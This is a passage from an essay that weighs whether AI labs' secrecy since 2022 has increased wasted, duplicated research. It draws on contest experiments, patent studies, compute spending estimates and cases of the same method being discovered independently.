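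Immediate sharing: 33 × 10.0 = 330 hours

No sharing: 46 × 14.1 ≈ 650 hours

Not all the extra hours were wasteful duplication. People who can't see a better solution may still be trying something new, and one of the 27 approaches might have turned out to be valuable on a harder problem. Part of the saving also came from fewer people entering when they knew others could copy them.

Sharing also narrowed the search. Participants examined the leading solutions and improved them, so their scores tended to rise together. This worked because the early leaders had found a good approach. On a problem where the obvious approach fails, the same behaviour could leave a whole group stuck. Boudreau and Lakhani warn that immediate sharing won't produce better results everywhere. They also ran each set of rules only once, so an unusually good early submission could explain much of the difference between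 the results.

The same narrowing may have followed the reform of patent publication. Hegde and colleagues measured originality by how many different fields a patent drew on. Originality had been rising before the reform and gradually fell afterwards. This result is weaker than their main findings because it only compares patents before and after the reform, without the European patents as a control.

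The contest is also an imperfect guide to what AI lost after 2022. When labs were more open, they published finished work but rarely shared experiments as they ran them, so they were closer to the group without sharing than to the group with immediate sharing. The contest suggests that labs could save a lot by sharing work in progress, but they weren't doing this before 2022, so they can't have lost those savings by publishing less.

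### What labs spend on experiments

Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI spent around $5 billion on compute for research and development in 2024, but only about $500 million of that, or 10%, on the final training runs of released models such as GPT-4.5. At first sight, this suggests that labs waste a lot of money, because a competitor that already knew what worked could, in principle, have skipped much of the other spending.

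The exact share is uncertain because the spending figures come from news reports of OpenAI's finances. Epoch AI has elsewhere described them as $3 billion for training models plus $1 billion for research compute, but was unsure what each category included. If the total was $4 billion, final training runs would account for 12.5% of it. Either way, about nine-tenths of the money went on things other than final training runs.

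Besides experiments, that remainder includes generating synthetic data, which can go straight into a model's training. Epoch AI also counted as final only the runs that produced models OpenAI released between April 2024 and March 2025, so the remainder would include a large run for a model released later or never released.

A failed experiment isn't necessarily wasteful either. Even a company with no competitors would have to try many ideas to find a good one, and would test a promising method on small models before risking it on a large one. To judge how much of OpenAI's spending was duplication, we would need to know what other labs had already learned. Epoch AI's estimate is compatible with OpenAI having wasted $225 million (5% of the remaining $4.5 billion) or $2.25 billion (50%) on needlessly repeating other labs' work.

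It can't show a trend, either, because it covers one year, after OpenAI had already stopped disclosing how it trained its best models. MiniMax and Zhipu also spend heavily on experiments, even though Chinese labs publish many of their methods and can study each other's released models. This suggests that a lab needs many experiments even when its competitors are fairly open, perhaps because it has to adapt their methods to its own data and machines.

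### Methods that two teams found separately

Several teams have found much the same method at about the same time since 2022. A clear case is speculative decoding, which speeds up a large language model by having a small one guess the next few words, which the large model checks all at once. Researchers at Google described it in November 2022, and a DeepMind team described nearly the same technique in February 2023. The Google team later called DeepMind's version independent.

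Google and DeepMind had the same parent company, so rivalry between companies can't explain why both teams did the work. The repetition was also useful because DeepMind showed that the method worked on a model with 70 billion parameters, while Google's main speed test used one with 11 billion.

In June 2023 a hobbyist known as kaiokendev and a team at Meta separately worked out how to make a Llama model handle much longer texts than it was trained on. Both rescaled the numbers that mark each word's position, so that positions in a long text fell within the range used in training. Meta's researchers wrote that they heard about the hobbyist's blog post just before they released their paper.

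Chinese labs have had similar coincidences. On 20 January 2025, DeepSeek and Moonshot both published reports on reasoning models trained mainly by rewarding correct final answers. Both labs left out more complicated techniques, such as searching a tree of possible next steps. Four weeks later, again on the same day, they published separate methods for focusing a model on the most relevant blocks of a long text.

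DeepSeek and Moonshot publish a great deal, but they still worked on the same ideas at the same time, because labs publish papers only after doing the research. More openness would have helped only if they had shared their plans or early results. Their two attention methods differ in their details, so other labs gained a choice of designs.

We can't tell from these examples whether separate discoveries have become more common, because we know about them only because both teams published. If two secretive labs discover the same method, outsiders may never find out about either discovery. As labs publish less, the number of known duplicates could therefore fall even while the true number rises. Chinchilla became known as a duplicate only because DeepMind published a result that people at OpenAI and Anthropic already knew.

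Failures are even harder to trace. In May 2023 OpenAI published *Let's Verify Step by Step*, which reported that scoring each step of a mathematical solution worked better than scoring only the final answer. OpenAI had used the scores to choose among finished solutions. DeepSeek tried rewarding each step while training R1, but gave up after running into many problems. OpenAI may have found the same problems while developing o1, in which case DeepSeek spent compute repeating a failure that OpenAI could have described in a paragraph. But OpenAI hasn't said how it trained o1, and it may have made the approach work.

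Researchers who have worked at two labs are best placed to say how often one repeated the other's failures, but they would have trouble doing so in public because naming a failed experiment could reveal both labs' secrets. Epoch AI describes several labs as scrambling to figure out reasoning at the same time. These labs probably tried some of the same bad ideas, but that is a guess.

### The case that secrecy increased waste

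Secrecy wastes the most work when competitors can't learn what they need from the finished product. Competitors couldn't tell from o1 which scoring rules OpenAI had tried, which settings made training unstable or how much data was enough. Each lab that followed had to find its own answers, and several probably duplicated each other's work.

Before publishing declined, companies sometimes published this sort of detail. When Meta released its OPT-175B model in May 2022, it also released its engineers' training logbook, with notes on hardware failures and points where training became unstable. A team planning a similar run could read about these problems before encountering them. Large training runs now cost far more, so avoidable mistakes are more expensive.

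The patent studies also give some reason to doubt that leaks can fully replace publication. Every American patent in Hegde and colleagues' sample had a twin that the European office published anyway, but publishing the American version sooner still changed what later inventors did. Information apparently helps more when it is easy to find than when it is merely available somewhere. A rumour about a training method, or a hint in a system card, is much harder to find and use than a paper with equations and test results.

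Delay adds to the waste, as it did in the four-lab example. If OpenAI kept its work on reasoning secret for about ten months, competitors could have spent that time on approaches OpenAI had already rejected. Once o1 came out, they could copy the general idea within months, but they couldn't recover any compute they had already spent on those approaches.

Even a small increase in duplication would be expensive. One percent of the $4.5 billion that OpenAI spent on compute outside its final training runs in 2024 is $45 million, before counting the researchers' time. Several other labs have large research budgets too.

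All this makes some increase in waste plausible, especially for settings and failed experiments, but doesn't show that the increase was large. The patent reform reduced the most direct measure of duplication by 3–14%, and there is no good reason to expect the same percentage in AI.

### The case that it made little difference

The decline in publishing mostly hid successes, because labs had never published many of their failures. Meta's logbook was memorable partly because it was so unusual. It is therefore fair to compare the decline with the selective publishing of 2021 rather than with full sharing. In the four-lab example, leaked successes alone removed most of the avoidable waste, and successes leak more easily than failures. Product launches show that something worked, and researchers take what they know to new jobs, so competitors learn which approaches to try.

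Open labs also publish much of what closed ones withhold. A company that wants to train a reasoning model no longer needs OpenAI's method, because DeepSeek and Mistral have described theirs, including some experiments that failed. These reports didn't exist when the leading American labs became secretive, so useful public knowledge about training may have grown even though those labs contribute less to it. This argument is stronger for methods a few months old than for whatever the leaders are trying now, which open labs may not have discovered yet.

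Labs would repeat much of this work even if it were published. A lab that reimplements a method learns how to fix and improve it, as Cohen and Levinthal's theory of absorptive capacity predicts, and finds out whether it works on the lab's own models. Few of the attempts to replicate papers from ICML 2026 came close to reproducing all the claims, so a lab that trusted every published result could waste more money than one that tested them first. Researchers estimating the cost of secrecy should exclude any repetition that a sensible lab would have done even with access to the paper.

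Secrecy may even have a benefit that offsets some of the waste. When Boudreau and Lakhani hid participants' work from each other, the participants produced 27 approaches, compared with 19 when they could see each other's work. Labs that can't see what their rivals are doing may likewise explore more widely. But if their researchers have similar hunches, secrecy could lead several labs to run the same experiments while adding little variety.

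The argument is convincing for the broad outline of major methods, which rivals seem to learn quickly whether or not anyone publishes. It is less convincing for the details, because an open lab's recipe can be worse than the secret one it replaces, and a follower using it may still spend heavily to close the gap.

### What else changed after 2022

ChatGPT's success gave labs a reason to publish less, but it also brought them much more money, more staff and more competitors. Any of these could have increased duplication on its own, so a rise in waste after 2022 wouldn't show that secrecy caused it.

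Spending is the easiest to confuse with waste. Suppose a lab spends $1 billion on research one year and $5 billion a few years later, and wastes 20% both times. The wasted money rises from $200 million to $1 billion, though the lab is no less efficient. Epoch AI reports that OpenAI has committed to spending about $50 billion on compute in 2026, roughly three times as much as in 2025. That includes running models for customers, so it isn't a research budget, but it shows how fast spending is growing. If research budgets have grown at a similar rate, the total amount wasted has almost certainly risen. The claim about publishing depends on whether the share of spending wasted has risen too.

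More labs also means more repetition, even if none of them becomes more secretive. Suppose every lab needs to know the answer to the same question, and each runs its own experiment to find it. With three labs, two of the three experiments are repeats. With six labs, five of the six are:

Three labs: 2 / 3 ≈ 67%

Six labs: 5 / 6 ≈ 83%

The share of repeats rises by about 17 percentage points without any change in how much the labs publish. In practice, new labs also bring new ideas, and some release their models and methods, so new entrants could raise or lower the share of repeats.

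Rapid hiring has a similarly mixed effect. New researchers may repeat experiments to learn how things work, or because they don't know what their colleagues have already tried. Some of a large lab's duplication may therefore be internal, and more publishing by competitors would not remove it. But people hired from rivals also remember what failed there.

Labs also put much more effort into reinforcement learning after o1. This was a new field, with more untested ideas and fewer settled rules than pre-training, so we would expect labs to make more of the same mistakes as each other for a while, even if they were completely open. AI tools may also be changing when it makes sense to repeat work. If an AI agent can set up a small experiment in an hour, running it again may take less effort than finding out whether somebody else has already done it.

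Comparing different kinds of research could help separate the effects of secrecy and these other changes. Labs still publish much of their safety research while withholding their best training methods. If secrecy causes waste, duplication should have grown more in training research than in safety research since 2022. But training research has also attracted far more money and compute, so an auditor with access to the labs' logs would have to compare projects of similar size and cost. The best comparison might be between training projects whose results a lab's rivals published and those whose results they kept secret.
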